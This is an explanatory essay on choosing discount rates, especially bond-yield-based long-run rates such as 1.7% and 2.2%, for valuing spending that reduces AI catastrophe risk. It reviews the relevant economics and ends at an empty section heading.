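# Should historical bond yields set the discount rate for reducing AI catastrophe risk?

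## What a discount rate does to the value of preventing a future catastrophe

A *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of a future benefit to compare it with a benefit today. Governments use discount rates to appraise railways, hospitals and pollution rules, whose costs mostly come early and whose benefits mostly come late. Spending on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) follows the same pattern. AI might one day cause a catastrophe, meaning here an event that kills a large share of humanity or all of it. A government or foundation can pay now for work that makes such an event less likely, such as research on keeping powerful AI systems under human control. The benefit, if there is one, is that some people will be alive in ten, thirty or a hundred years who otherwise would not be. The funder needs some view of what that benefit is worth today.

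One proposal is to take the discount rate from the bond market. *Discounting the distant future* (Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 2023) uses long records of government bonds to estimate that the rate for the distant future is about 1.7% a year in the UK and 2.2% in the US. Official rates tend to be higher. The UK government uses 3% for most projects, and US regulators use both 3% and 7%. How much the choice of rate matters depends on how far off the benefit is.

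### The discount factor

The *present value* of a future benefit is the sum of money today that an analyst treats as equally good. At a discount rate of 7%, $107 next year is as good as $100 now, so one divides by 1.07 for each year of waiting. The US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews federal regulations, works through a case of this kind in OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*: a cost of $200 million comes to $187 million if it starts one year later, $175 million if it starts two years later and $163 million after three. In general, today's value of one unit of benefit that arrives t years from now is

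discount factor = 1 / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate written as a decimal (0.07 for 7%). To get the present value, one multiplies the expected benefit by the discount factor. "Expected" matters here, because safety work may achieve nothing. The expected benefit is the size of the benefit times the probability that the work brings it about.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years | Years for the value to halve |
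|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | $0.845 | $0.603 | $0.185 | 41 |
| 2.2% | $0.804 | $0.521 | $0.113 | 32 |
| 3% | $0.744 | $0.412 | $0.052 | 23 |
| 7% | $0.508 | $0.131 | $0.001 | 10 |

The present values in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 1.7 at ten years, 4.6 at thirty and 160 at a hundred. Each further year multiplies this gap by 1.07/1.017, or about 1.05, so it doubles roughly every fourteen years. The half-point difference between the UK and US bond estimates changes a ten-year benefit by only 5%, but a hundred-year benefit by more than 60%. The economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, who reviewed the UK government's discount rate for its finance ministry, HM Treasury, write that long-term appraisals are "hypersensitive" to the rate and that any error in estimating it compounds over time (*Green Book Discount Rate Review*, 2026).

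The official rates in the table have changed recently. The UK government cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in its autumn Budget, as University of York (2026) reported. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced its 3% and 7% rates with a single rate of 2% in 2023, but rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. OMB also publishes discount rates every year, but these apply only to lease-purchase and cost-effectiveness analysis, not to regulations or to the costs and benefits of public investment (OMB, 2026).

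### Bonds, yields and inflation

A *government bond* is a loan to a government. An investor who pays £100 today for a promise of £105 in a year earns a yield of 5%. Five-year UK government bonds paid about that much in November 2026, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. This 5% is a *nominal interest rate*, which means it doesn't account for changes in prices. If prices rise by 3% over the year, the investor can buy only about 2% more than before. That 2% is the *real interest rate*, the nominal rate minus inflation.

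Public bodies discount in real terms. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance for UK officials, analysts remove inflation from their figures before discounting them. Adding the inflation rate to the discount rate would then adjust for inflation twice and undervalue the benefits.

The *maturity* of a bond is the time until the government repays it, and the *yield curve* plots bond yields against maturity. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026, inflation-protected UK bonds had real yields of 1.7% at ten years, 2.1% at fifteen, 2.2% at both twenty and thirty, and 2.0% at forty. Long bonds usually yield more than short ones because lending for longer is riskier. A *yield curve inversion* is a period when long bonds yield less than short ones, such as when three-month bonds yield 3% and ten-year bonds yield 2%.

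Bond yields are relevant to discounting because a bond's price gives a discount factor directly. With a ten-year real yield of 1.7%, a promise of £100 of today's purchasing power in ten years sells for about £84.50 now, which gives the 0.845 in the table's first entry. Anyone can therefore look up how investors trade resources now against safe resources in ten years. Few bonds run much beyond thirty years, so the rate for later dates, such as a hundred years from now, has to come from a model.

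### Putting a price on a smaller chance of catastrophe

*Cost-benefit analysis* supports funding a project if its discounted expected benefits exceed its costs. This requires valuing prevented deaths in money, the same unit as bond prices. Agencies use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is based on what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $11.8 million.

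That was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, and it appears in Shulman and Thornley's chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which applies the ordinary cost-benefit test to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Agencies get such figures by asking people what they would pay to reduce a small risk of death, or by observing how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. The VSL therefore measures how people trade money against small risks, not what their lives are worth to them. A government makes the same kind of trade when it buys a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

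In a hypothetical case, an AI catastrophe would kill 200 million Americans, and a programme that costs $500 million today would lower its probability by one in two million. The programme averts 100 deaths in expectation, which at $11.8 million each are worth $1.18 billion before discounting. If the catastrophe would have struck in ten years, this benefit has a present value of $997 million at 1.7% and $600 million at 7%, and it exceeds the programme's cost at every rate in the table. If the catastrophe is a hundred years off, the present value is $219 million at 1.7% and a little over $1 million at 7%, so the programme fails at every rate. At thirty years, the result depends on the rate. The benefit is worth $712 million at 1.7% and $614 million at 2.2%, but $486 million at 3% and $155 million at 7%, so the programme passes with either bond estimate and fails with either official rate. With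 a lower cost or a larger cut in risk, the programme could pass for more distant catastrophes.

The invented case also fixes the date of the catastrophe, which nobody knows. Analysts often describe uncertain timing with a *hazard rate*, the yearly probability that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Shulman and Thornley combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of at least 17% over the next hundred years. If the risk is the same in every decade, this makes about 1.85% a decade, or a hazard rate of roughly 0.19% a year. (Dividing 17% by a hundred gives a slightly lower figure, because it ignores that each year's hazard applies only if the world has got that far.)

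When a hazard is spread over many years, so are the benefits of reducing it, and the discount rate matters less than the hundred-year column suggests. A safety measure that averts an expected loss of $1 million every year for a century is worth about $48 million today at 1.7% and $14 million at 7%. The ratio is 3.4, compared with 160 for a benefit that arrives only in year 100, because the early years make up so much of the total.

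A hazard rate also reduces the value of distant benefits. A new hospital is no use in year 80 if a catastrophe killed its patients in year 60, so a constant hazard rate h multiplies a benefit in year t by (1 − h)^t, much as a discount rate would. At 0.19% a year, the multiplier is 0.83 after a century. The 3.5% rate in HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance included one percentage point for "catastrophic risk", though that point also covered natural disasters and a premium for general economic risk. An analyst who uses such a rate for AI risk and also includes the probability of catastrophe in the expected benefits may count the same danger twice.

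### Three uses of an interest rate

So far r has been only a number in a formula. People use interest rates for at least three purposes in this kind of work, and a rate that suits one purpose can be quite wrong for another.

Economists can use an interest rate to compare the value of future goods with that of present goods. They call this a *consumption discount rate* because it applies to money and goods rather than wellbeing. One reason it may be above zero is that people will probably be richer in the future, and an extra $100 benefits a rich person less than a poor one. In its February guidance, HM Treasury put this "wealth effect" at 2% a year by multiplying expected growth in consumption per person (2%) by a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they grow richer (1.0).

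That reasoning does not apply to survival, because being rich does not make an extra year of life less welcome. The same guidance therefore left out the wealth effect for health and life, and discounted effects on them at 1.5%. Freeman and Groom recommended converting health into money year by year, letting its price rise with incomes, and then discounting at the ordinary rate, which gives nearly the same result. The invented programme above held the VSL at $11.8 million forever. If the VSL instead grew by 2% a year, that growth would cancel almost all of a 2.2% discount rate.

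A discount rate can also include *pure time preference*, which gives wellbeing less weight only because it comes later, whether or not anyone is richer by then. HM Treasury sets it at 0.5%, which gives the wellbeing of a person a century from now about 61% of the weight of the same wellbeing today. Treating the whole 1.7% from the UK bond estimate as pure time preference would lower that weight to 19%. Some economists and philosophers hold that the right rate of pure time preference is zero.

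An interest rate can also measure what unspent money would earn. Before 2003, the UK government set its discount rate this way, using the return that HM Treasury would expect on funds left in the private sector. The 7% rate in the US has a similar basis. According to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, a critique by the advocacy group EDGI, it represents returns on investment, while the 3% rate represents consumption. If a foundation's endowment earns 5% a year after inflation, $100 million that it does not spend on AI safety now will be $163 million in ten years. The grant makes sense today only if it does more good than $163 million would do then.

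A single market yield does not separate expected growth from the discount people place on later wellbeing. Suppose extra money matters less to people as they get richer, at the rate HM Treasury assumes. A real yield of 2% then fits both a society that expects 2% growth and gives later people full weight, and one that expects no growth and discounts wellbeing by 2% for every year of delay. The two societies would pay the same price for a bond but could disagree greatly about how much the survival of people in the next century matters.

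The case for discounting AI risk reduction at historical bond yields is strongest when the rate is used to compare safe future money with present money. Bond yields are also a reasonable measure of what unspent money would earn, at least for a government that would otherwise repay its debts, but a poorer one for a foundation that holds shares. The case is weakest when the rate is used to decide how much people who live later should count.

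## Estimating a long-run rate from a century of bond yields

Farmer and colleagues estimate a discount rate for dates beyond the maturities of existing bonds. They fit a statistical model to past movements in real interest rates, then calculate what a bond of any maturity would cost if rates kept moving that way. They had climate policy in mind, but the method does not depend on what the money is spent on. It produces a *long-run rate*, the constant rate at which the discount factor shrinks at very distant dates.

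### Real interest rates in the UK and the US

For each country they collected yields on three-month Treasury bills and ten-year government bonds, along with a consumer price index. The bill yields cover 1900 to 2012 in the UK and 1920 to 2012 in the US. The ten-year yields and the price indices start in 1694 in the UK and in 1820 in the US. The oldest UK figures may not be bond yields. *Valuing the Future and Discounting in Random Environments* (Masoliver, Montero and colleagues, 2022), a review by five of the same six researchers, lists a UK series with the same dates and the same 309 entries. It describes the series as a "discount rate" in the banker's sense, a rate for short-term lending, which the researchers used because they had no bond yields.

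An investor knows a bond's nominal yield on the day of purchase but not the inflation to come. To get real rates, Farmer and colleagues subtract actual inflation, using the average over the next ten years for a ten-year bond and the same year's inflation for a bill. In effect, they assume that investors forecast inflation perfectly. Suppose people buy a ten-year bond at 5% because they expect 3% inflation, and inflation then averages 8%. They expected to earn a real 2%, but the series records −3%. Some of the negative rates in the record are therefore the result of unexpected inflation, and lenders did not knowingly accept them.

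Real rates were often negative. In the UK, the real three-month rate was below zero 32% of the time and the real ten-year rate 38% of the time. The US figures are 32% and 30%. UK three-month rates dropped to around −10% in four separate periods, and US rates went below −10% during the Second World War.

The share of years with negative real rates depends on the period studied. *Statistical analysis and stochastic interest rate modelling for valuing the future* (Perelló, Montero and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of fourteen countries by five of the same researchers, found 45 such years in the UK, or 14% of a record that starts in 1694. But 45 years would be 40% of the time since 1900, so the two results are consistent if most of the UK's negative years were in the twentieth century.

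Yield curve inversions were common too. The real ten-year rate was lower than the three-month rate slightly more than half the time in the UK and 32% of the time in the US. So we can't assume that a hundred-year rate is higher than a ten-year rate just because the loan is longer.

### A model in which rates can be negative

Finance researchers built most of their bond-pricing models for nominal rates, which seldom fall below zero because a lender can hold cash instead. In the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model, one of the most popular, the rate's random movements shrink as it approaches zero, and an upward pull keeps it from going negative. In the log-normal model, every change is proportional to the current rate, so a rate of 2% can halve repeatedly without reaching zero. Both models therefore give zero probability to negative rates, although real rates were negative about a third of the time. According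 to Farmer and colleagues, earlier researchers usually forced the historical rates to be positive so that they would fit the model.

They use the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model* instead, which physicists devised to describe the motion of small particles in a fluid and which economists call the Vasicek model. Random shocks push the real rate up or down, and a pull brings it back towards a fixed average. The further the rate has strayed, the stronger the pull. Nothing special happens at zero. As an equation:

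dr = −α(r − m) dt + k dW

Here dr is the change in the real rate r over a very short time dt, m is the average to which the rate returns, and α is the speed of that return. The random shock dW is as likely to be positive as negative, and k sets the size of the shocks. The UK estimate of α is 0.82, so half of a shock wears off in about ten months. The US estimate is 0.65, which lengthens that time to about thirteen months.

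Rates in this model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of k/√(2α), which is about 7 percentage points in the UK and 5 in the US. The average rates are below 1%, so negative rates are common. Extreme years occur more often in the historical data than a normal distribution implies, but Farmer and colleagues accept the model as a reasonable first approximation.

### Why uncertain rates lower the long-run rate

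Nobody knows what interest rates will be over the next century, so a discount factor for a distant date has to be some kind of average. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued for averaging the discount factors rather than the rates, and the two methods give very different results.

Suppose the discount rate will be either 1% or 7% forever, with equal probability, and everyone learns tomorrow which it is. *Declining Discount Rates*, by Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, uses these two rates as an example. A benefit of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth $368 today at 1% and 91 cents at 7%. The average of these values is $184, which is equivalent to discounting at a single rate of 1.69%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only $18, a tenth as much. The equivalent rate is 3.96% for a benefit one year away and 1.17%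 for one 400 years away. It falls because the 7% case contributes less and less to the average value as the horizon lengthens. At very long horizons only the lowest possible rate matters, which is the result Weitzman's title refers to.

The argument works only if low rates tend to last. If a new coin toss each year set the rate at either 1% or 7%, high and low years would mostly cancel over a century. The equivalent rate would stay at 3.96% however long the horizon, and the $1,000 would be worth only $19. Cropper and colleagues likewise say that the rate declines only if the uncertainty is persistent.

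The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that Weitzman's argument gives the opposite result if one calculates what today's spending would otherwise have grown into, rather than the present value of the future benefit. Over a century, $1 grows to $2.72 at 1% and to $1,097 at 7%, an average of $550. A project that costs $1 now must therefore return $550 in a hundred years, compared with $5.42 under Weitzman's method. Gollier's method implies a rate of 6.3%, which rises towards the *highest* possible rate as the horizon lengthens.

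Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the conflict together. Both sums treat a dollar as equally valuable in either future, but people would be far richer after a century of 7% returns than after a century of 1% returns, so an extra dollar would matter much less to them. Gollier and Weitzman weight the dollars in each future by how much they matter, assuming that people save optimally. The two methods then give the same rate, which falls over time towards its lowest possible value if the differences between the futures are permanent. In one standard case, where wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, the answer is exactly Weitzman's $5.42.

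The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model lies between the permanent split and the yearly coin toss, because shocks last for a while and then fade. A shock of one percentage point that fades at speed α adds a total of 1/α points to the interest accumulated over the following years. Over a long period, the variance of accumulated interest therefore grows by k²/α² per year. Accumulated interest is normally distributed in this model, so averaging discount factors instead of rates lowers the long-run rate by half of that yearly increase, to k²/(2α²) below the average rate. The reduction is larger when shocks are bigger (higher k) or take longer to fade (lower α).

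### Working out 1.7% and 2.2%

When interest rates rise, the price of an existing long bond falls, and most investors want compensation for that risk. The *market price of risk*, written q, is the extra yearly return they demand for each percentage point of standard deviation in a bond's return. Masoliver and colleagues explain in their 2022 review why the same q can be used for bonds of every maturity. In the model, the same shocks move all bond prices, so a trader could combine two bonds to cancel their risks. If the two bonds had different values of q, the trader could make a risk-free profit, and that opportunity would not last.

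With this premium, the long-run rate is

long-run rate = m + qk/α − k²/(2α²)

The ratio k/α is the standard deviation of the yearly return on a very long bond. It is about 10.9 percentage points for the UK and 8.9 for the US. The risk premium is q times this ratio, and the reduction from Weitzman's averaging is half the ratio's square. The premium exceeds the reduction when q is larger than half of k/α, which is about 0.05 here.

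Farmer and colleagues estimated m, k and α from the three-month rates, using one observation a year, and then chose q so that the model also reproduced the average ten-year rate. Yearly observations of a rate that moves every day distort the estimates, especially α. To correct for this, they simulated the model day by day, applied the same estimation procedure to the simulated data a thousand times, and adjusted the parameters by the average error. The correction lowered α by a little over a tenth and changed the other parameters only slightly.

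| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Average real three-month rate (m) | 0.84% | 0.83% |
| Size of shocks (k) | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| Speed of return (α) | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Market price of risk (q) | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Premium for risk (qk/α) | +1.41% | +1.78% |
| Reduction for uncertainty (k²/2α²) | −0.59% | −0.40% |
| Published long-run rate | 1.69% | 2.21% |

For the UK the sum is 0.84 + 1.41 − 0.59, or about 1.7%, and for the US it is 0.83 + 1.78 − 0.40, or about 2.2%. (The UK terms add up to 1.66% rather than 1.69% because the parameters are rounded.) The average three-month rate is nearly the same in both countries, so the half-point difference comes from the other two terms. US investors earned a larger premium on long bonds, and US rates were less volatile.

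### How much depends on the risk premium

Most of each estimated rate is compensation for bearing risk. Without the market price of risk, the formula gives about 0.25% for the UK and 0.43% for the US. A benefit of $1,000 in a hundred years would be worth $780 today at the UK rate instead of about $185, and $650 at the US rate instead of $110.

The evidence for the size of that payment is weak. Farmer and colleagues report a 5th-to-95th percentile range for q, across their simulations, of −0.04 to 0.34 in the UK and 0.02 to 0.43 in the US. The UK range includes zero, which would mean no premium. In their review a year earlier, Masoliver and colleagues had left q out because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. Adding the three-month bills made an estimate possible, since the difference in yield between two maturities shows what investors earned for holding the longer one.

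The argument that q must be the same for every bond assumes that traders can buy and sell the risk in question. But as Farmer and colleagues mention in an appendix, nobody can trade the kind of real interest rate they use, which is a nominal yield minus the inflation that followed. The bonds in their data promised fixed sums of money, so buyers bore inflation risk as well as the risk that real rates would change. Some of the 1.41 and 1.78 points may therefore be compensation for inflation risk. Inflation-linked bonds don't carry that risk, and the researchers list them among the data that could improve the estimate.

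The ranges for the long-run rate itself are surprisingly narrow given how poorly the data constrain q. They run from 0.76% to 2.63% for the UK and from 1.35% to 3.07% for the US. This is because the model has to reproduce the average ten-year rate, so an estimate of m that is too low goes with an estimate of q that is too high, and the two errors largely cancel. With the published parameters, the model's formula for a ten-year bond gives an average real yield of about 1.6% in the UK and 2.0% in the US. Going from ten years to the infinitely distant future adds only a tenth of a percentage point in the UK and two tenths in the US.

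The method therefore gives nearly the same result as taking the average real yield on ten-year bonds and applying it to the distant future. The older centuries in the dataset seem to have had little influence on that result, since Perelló and colleagues found average real rates of 3.4% for the UK since 1694 and 3.2% for the US since 1820, far above 1.6% and 2.0%. Whether a ten-year yield can be used this way depends on how long shocks to interest rates last, because long-lasting shocks would make the hundred-year rate lower than the ten-year rate.

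### How well the model fits

To test the model, Farmer and colleagues simulated it a thousand times and compared the results with the historical record.

| | UK record | UK model | US record | US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real three-month rate negative | 32% | 43% | 32% | 42% |
| Real ten-year rate negative | 38% | 34% | 30% | 26% |
| Yield curve inverted | about 50% | 46% | 32% | 41% |
| Correlation of three-month and ten-year rates | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

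The model matches the data on negative rates and inversions decently, considering that it has only four parameters. The match is less impressive than it looks for ten-year rates, because the simulated rates varied much less than the real ones and the researchers added random noise until the spread was right. Without that noise, the published parameters imply a negative ten-year rate only about 3% of the time in the UK and less than 1% in the US.

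The mismatch arises because shocks in the model fade within a year or two, so they mostly cancel over ten years and the model's ten-year rate hardly moves. Actual ten-year rates moved a great deal. The record may contain large errors in people's inflation forecasts, which the method counts as movements in real rates. Or real rates may have a slow component that the model lacks. In the second case, shocks last longer than the estimates of α imply, Weitzman's effect is stronger, and the long-run rate should be lower than 1.7% or 2.2%.

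Perelló and colleagues tried a version of the model with such a slow component, in which the average m drifts and returns to a fixed level. When m returned twenty times more slowly than the rate itself, the US long-run rate fell from 1.8% to practically zero. Their records are too short to estimate the speed of this drift, so their result shows that the drift lowers the long-run rate and that the effect could be large, but not how large it is.

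### How uncertain the estimates are

The ranges of 0.76% to 2.63% and 1.35% to 3.07% come from simulations too. Farmer and colleagues generated artificial histories from their fitted model, estimated the long-run rate from each, and recorded how much the estimates varied. In these histories the model is correct by construction and its parameters never change, so the ranges measure only the error from having a short sample. The researchers call them lower bounds on the real uncertainty.

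The parameters seem to change over time. When the researchers split each series into four equal periods, the average rate ranged from −0.4% to 3.5% in the UK and from −1.2% to 2.2% in the US. The size of the shocks varied even more, from 1.8% to 15.6% in the UK. With α held at their initial UK estimate of 0.93, uncertainty would lower the long-run rate by 0.02 percentage points in the calmest period and 1.4 points in the most volatile.

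*Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (Masoliver, Montero and colleagues, 2013), the first version of the fourteen-country study, calculated the long-run rate itself, without a risk premium, for each quarter of the record. The rate ranged from 0.6% to 4.0% in the UK and from 0.3% to 3.8% in the US. The UK, the US and Denmark were the only countries where it stayed positive in all four quarters. The differences between periods were more than ten times the ordinary standard errors. More generally, Gollier and Weitzman see "no deep reason of principle" for projecting past returns into the distant future, since the pace of technological progress, among other things, could be quite different.

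Weitzman's argument also applies to ignorance about the parameters. Crediting the economist Andrew Metrick, Weitzman noted that if nobody knows the average to which rates return, that uncertainty never fades, even if every shock does, so it works like the permanent split between 1% and 7%. The effect is small for the ranges above. If the long-run rate has a standard error of half a point, averaging over it lowers the effective rate for a hundred-year benefit by about an eighth of a point. The effect grows with the square of the standard error, so a standard error of two points would lower the rate by two points.

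Even within the published ranges, the choice of rate matters a great deal over a century. A benefit of $1 in a hundred years is worth 47 cents today at the low end of the UK range and 7 cents at the high end. The UK range includes the 1.4% that Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate change for the UK government, but excludes the UK's official 3%, which falls just inside the US range. The choice matters less for a benefit thirty years away. At that distance, the hypothetical $500 million safety programme from the previous section passes the cost-benefit test at any rate below about 2.9%. That covers the entire UK range and all but the top of the US range, where the present value of the benefit falls to $470 million.

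### The Spanish result

The fourteen-country study by Perelló and colleagues also found that Spain had a high average real rate of 6.7% but a long-run rate of −36%, which nobody would use. A negative long-run rate means that a benefit is worth more the longer people wait for it. With the Spanish parameters and a starting rate of 1%, a promise of $1 in a hundred years would be worth more than $10,000 today.

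The Spanish estimate is so low because α was only 0.0167, which means a typical shock lasted sixty years. The shocks themselves were fairly small, with a size, k, of about 1.5% a year, compared with 8.9% in the later UK estimate. But dividing k by such a small α gives 92 percentage points, and half the square of that is about 42.5%. Subtracting this from 6.7% leaves a long-run rate of −36%.

The estimate of α was also very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.0137, nearly as large as the estimate itself. If α were one standard error higher, the Spanish long-run rate would be about −6%, and if it were one standard error lower, the rate would be below −1,000%. The published standard error of 7 points for the −36% estimate is too small to reflect this uncertainty. In the 2013 version, Masoliver and colleagues instead estimated α from how the correlation between past and present rates fades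 over time, and got −6.4% for Spain. With the change of method, the number of countries with positive long-run rates fell from nine of the fourteen in 2013 to four in 2020.

The researchers do not recommend using discount factors that grow with time. They suggest treating hyperinflation as an aberration, because people then abandon government bonds for land and gold, and bond yields no longer measure what savers can earn. This is sensible for Germany, where runaway inflation made the average real rate negative, but Spain's average was well above zero. The Spanish figure results from the model, which sets no lower limit on real rates. When α is tiny, they can sink to −20% and stay there for decades, and a few such hypothetical histories dominate the average. Actual savers would have moved their money into something else long before then. Weitzman's proof avoids this problem by assuming that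 the long-run rate is not negative in any possible future.

The UK and US estimates from 2023 look much safer in this respect, since even the low ends of their ranges for α are 0.47 and 0.36. But the 2020 study estimated the US α at only 0.06, with a standard error of 0.026, and lowering α by one standard error cuts that study's US long-run rate from 1.8% to −1.0%. Much of the tenfold gap between the two US values of α probably comes from the treatment of inflation. The 2020 study subtracted ten-year averages of inflation from ten-year yields, so the figures for neighbouring years share nine years of inflation data, which makes them similar. The 2023 study estimated α from three-month bills and a single year's inflation, which removes this overlap but may also hide real slow movements. A century of data contains too few decades-long swings to tell how much of the persistence comes from the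 averaging and how much from interest rates themselves.

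## How the estimate changes with other data and models

The figures of 1.7% and 2.2% depend on how long shocks to interest rates last, and a century of data is too little to determine that. Other economists have used longer records, treated inflation differently or looked at house prices instead of bonds. Most of their rates for a hundred years ahead lie between 2% and 4%, so the estimates by Farmer and colleagues are at the low end.

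### Random walks and fixed averages

Newell and Pizer (2003), in an earlier paper also titled *Discounting the distant future*, fitted two models to yields on long-term US government bonds from 1798 to 1999. In a *random walk*, every change in the rate is permanent, so the range of plausible rates keeps widening. In a *mean-reverting* model, rates drift back to a fixed average, as they do in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model. Both models use the logarithm of the rate, which rules out negative rates. Newell and Pizer simulated 100,000 possible futures for each model, all starting at 4%, and averaged the discount factors.

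The results are *forward rates*. A forward rate is the rate at which value shrinks over a single future year, such as from year 100 to year 101. Under the random walk model, the forward rate falls from 4% to 2% after 100 years and to 1% after 200. Under the mean-reversion model, it stays above 3% for 200 years.

A hundred-year benefit is discounted at the higher rates of the earlier years as well as the 2% forward rate in year 100, so its overall discount rate is above 2%. With the random walk, $100 in a hundred years is worth $5.09 today, the same as at a constant 3.0%. With mean reversion, it is worth $2.61, the same as at a constant 3.7%. The US rate from Farmer and colleagues gives about $11. Much of that gap arises because Newell and Pizer started at 4%, the approximate average over their two centuries of data, although bonds yielded about 3% in 2000.

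Newell and Pizer could not tell from the bond data which model was right. They estimated that 97.6% of any shock survives from one year to the next, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, half of a shock remains after almost thirty years, whereas in a random walk 100% survives each year and the shock never fades. When they started with equal odds on the two models, the data raised the probability of the random walk only to 59%.

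They preferred the random walk anyway, because after thirty or forty years of unusually low rates they would expect low rates to continue. They also checked what each model would have predicted in the past. Even the bottom of the 95% range of a mean-reverting forecast from 1899 would have been too high from the late 1930s on. The US Environmental Protection Agency later averaged the two models and recommended 2.5% for projects that span generations.

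Groom, Koundouri and colleagues (2004), in another paper with the same main title, fitted five models to the same bond data. In the *regime-switching model*, rates jump between a low regime averaging 3.28% and a high regime averaging 5.55%. In the *state-space model*, the persistence of shocks drifts over time. The forward rate in year 100 is 4.09% in the regime-switching model and 2.10% in the state-space model. A payment of $100 in that year is worth $1.65 today with the first and $8.41 with the second, a fivefold difference. For the damage from a ton of carbon, which is spread over centuries, the gap narrows to a factor of 2.8.

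Groom and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with the forward rates implied by the prices of inflation-indexed US bonds to choose between the models. The state-space model came closest on all five measures of error. The regime-switching model came second on three and last on two. These results only weakly favour the lower rates, because the bonds run for thirty years at most and their prices reflect what investors expected, which may not be what happens.

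### Inflation that lenders did not expect

The data behind all of these results have a flaw. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2015), in *Declining discount rates and the 'Fisher Effect'*, point out that the series consists of nominal yields before 1950 and real yields afterwards. The long-lasting movements are in the nominal part. When Freeman and colleagues tested the real yields alone, they could reject a random walk, but not after applying Newell and Pizer's three-year averaging, which makes any series look more persistent.

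They therefore modelled nominal yields and inflation as two linked series. If lenders foresee inflation and demand full compensation, each extra point of inflation should add a point to nominal yields. Five ways of estimating this effect gave results from 0.29 to 2.26 points, but the resulting discount rates were similar. From a starting rate of 4%, all five fall below 3% after 25 years, below 2% after 170 and below 1% after 400, so the forward rate a century ahead is between 2% and 3%.

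This method also uses a ten-year average of actual inflation in place of the inflation lenders expected, much as Farmer and colleagues did, so unexpected inflation again shows up as a low or negative real rate.

War makes this worse because governments borrow heavily, prices rise, and the state often holds down its own borrowing costs through *financial repression*, which includes legal ceilings on interest rates and rules that require banks to hold government debt. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped Treasury yields from 1942 to 1951, a period that includes some of the most negative real rates in the US record. Savers had few legal alternatives, so their returns are weak evidence of how they would have traded present money for future money.

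Correcting for surprise inflation would probably raise the estimates of 1.7% for the UK and 2.2% for the US, because the largest surprises of the twentieth century, in the world wars and the 1970s, were mostly inflationary. Correcting for unexpected deflation, which was common in the US before 1950, would lower them. Both estimates are close to the average real yield on ten-year bonds, so an error in that average changes them by almost the same amount. If inflation exceeded expectations by half a percentage point a year over the whole record, the corrected rates would be about 2.2% for the UK and 2.7% for the US.

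### A falling trend or a shifting level

A much longer record gives a better chance of measuring how long shocks last. In *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022) study long-term government borrowing in eight countries that account for at least 65% of advanced economies' output in every year. They exclude 339 loans that rulers forced on their lenders, for which the most common interest rate was zero.

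The estimate of expected inflation is a weighted average of inflation over the previous seven years, with a weight of 33% on the latest year. A sudden year of 10% inflation therefore lowers the measured real rate by only 3.3 points, starting the following year. This average is closer to what a lender could have known than the inflation that came later, but it assumes that lenders never look ahead.

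Rogoff and colleagues find that real rates have fallen by about 1.7 percentage points per century since the 1300s. Half of a typical departure from this trend disappears within one to three years. The researchers reject a random walk for the global average and for each of the eight countries.

They suggest that earlier researchers missed the return to trend because their records were too short. In simulations, their test detected it 63% of the time with 50 years of data, 88% with 75 years and almost always with 700. By that standard, Newell and Pizer's two centuries of data should have been enough. Newell and Pizer more likely failed to rule out a random walk because their series mixed nominal and real yields and was averaged.

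The short-lived shocks support the model used by Farmer and colleagues, but the falling trend does not, because rates in that model return to a fixed average. If the trend were at 2% today and kept falling at the same pace, it would reach 0.3% in a hundred years. A $100 payment then would be worth about $32 now, compared with $14 at a constant 2%.

Projecting the trend that far would be rash. According to the NBER's research summary, *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, the pattern does not appear in the last 150 years of data. Its cause is also unclear. Rogoff and colleagues find that neither population growth nor economic growth explains it, and they mention falling default risk and easier bond trading among other possible explanations. If yields fell because bonds became safer and easier to sell, the rate on a perfectly safe loan may have fallen much less.

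Rates might also return quickly to a level that itself moves. Bauer and Rudebusch proposed such a model in 2020, calling the moving level a "shifting endpoint". According to Rogoff and colleagues, Bauer and Rudebusch developed the model to explain the extreme persistence of interest rates, and their tests on ten-year US yields from 1971 to 2018 found no return to a fixed average. In such a model, the best guess for the rate in the distant future is the current endpoint, and an average over the past century can be badly out of date.

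A moving endpoint also strengthens Weitzman's effect, because its shocks do not fade. If the endpoint takes a random step each year, typically of 0.1 percentage points, uncertainty lowers the forward rate in year 100 by half a point. If the steps are typically 0.2 points, it lowers the rate by two points. Steps this small are very hard to distinguish from noise with only a few decades of data.

Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing's *Rethinking Short-Term Real Interest Rates and Term Spreads Using Very Long-Run Data* also finds that short-term rates return quickly to trend. It disputes the common view that their long-run level fell permanently after the 2008 financial crisis.

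### Bonds from countries that survived

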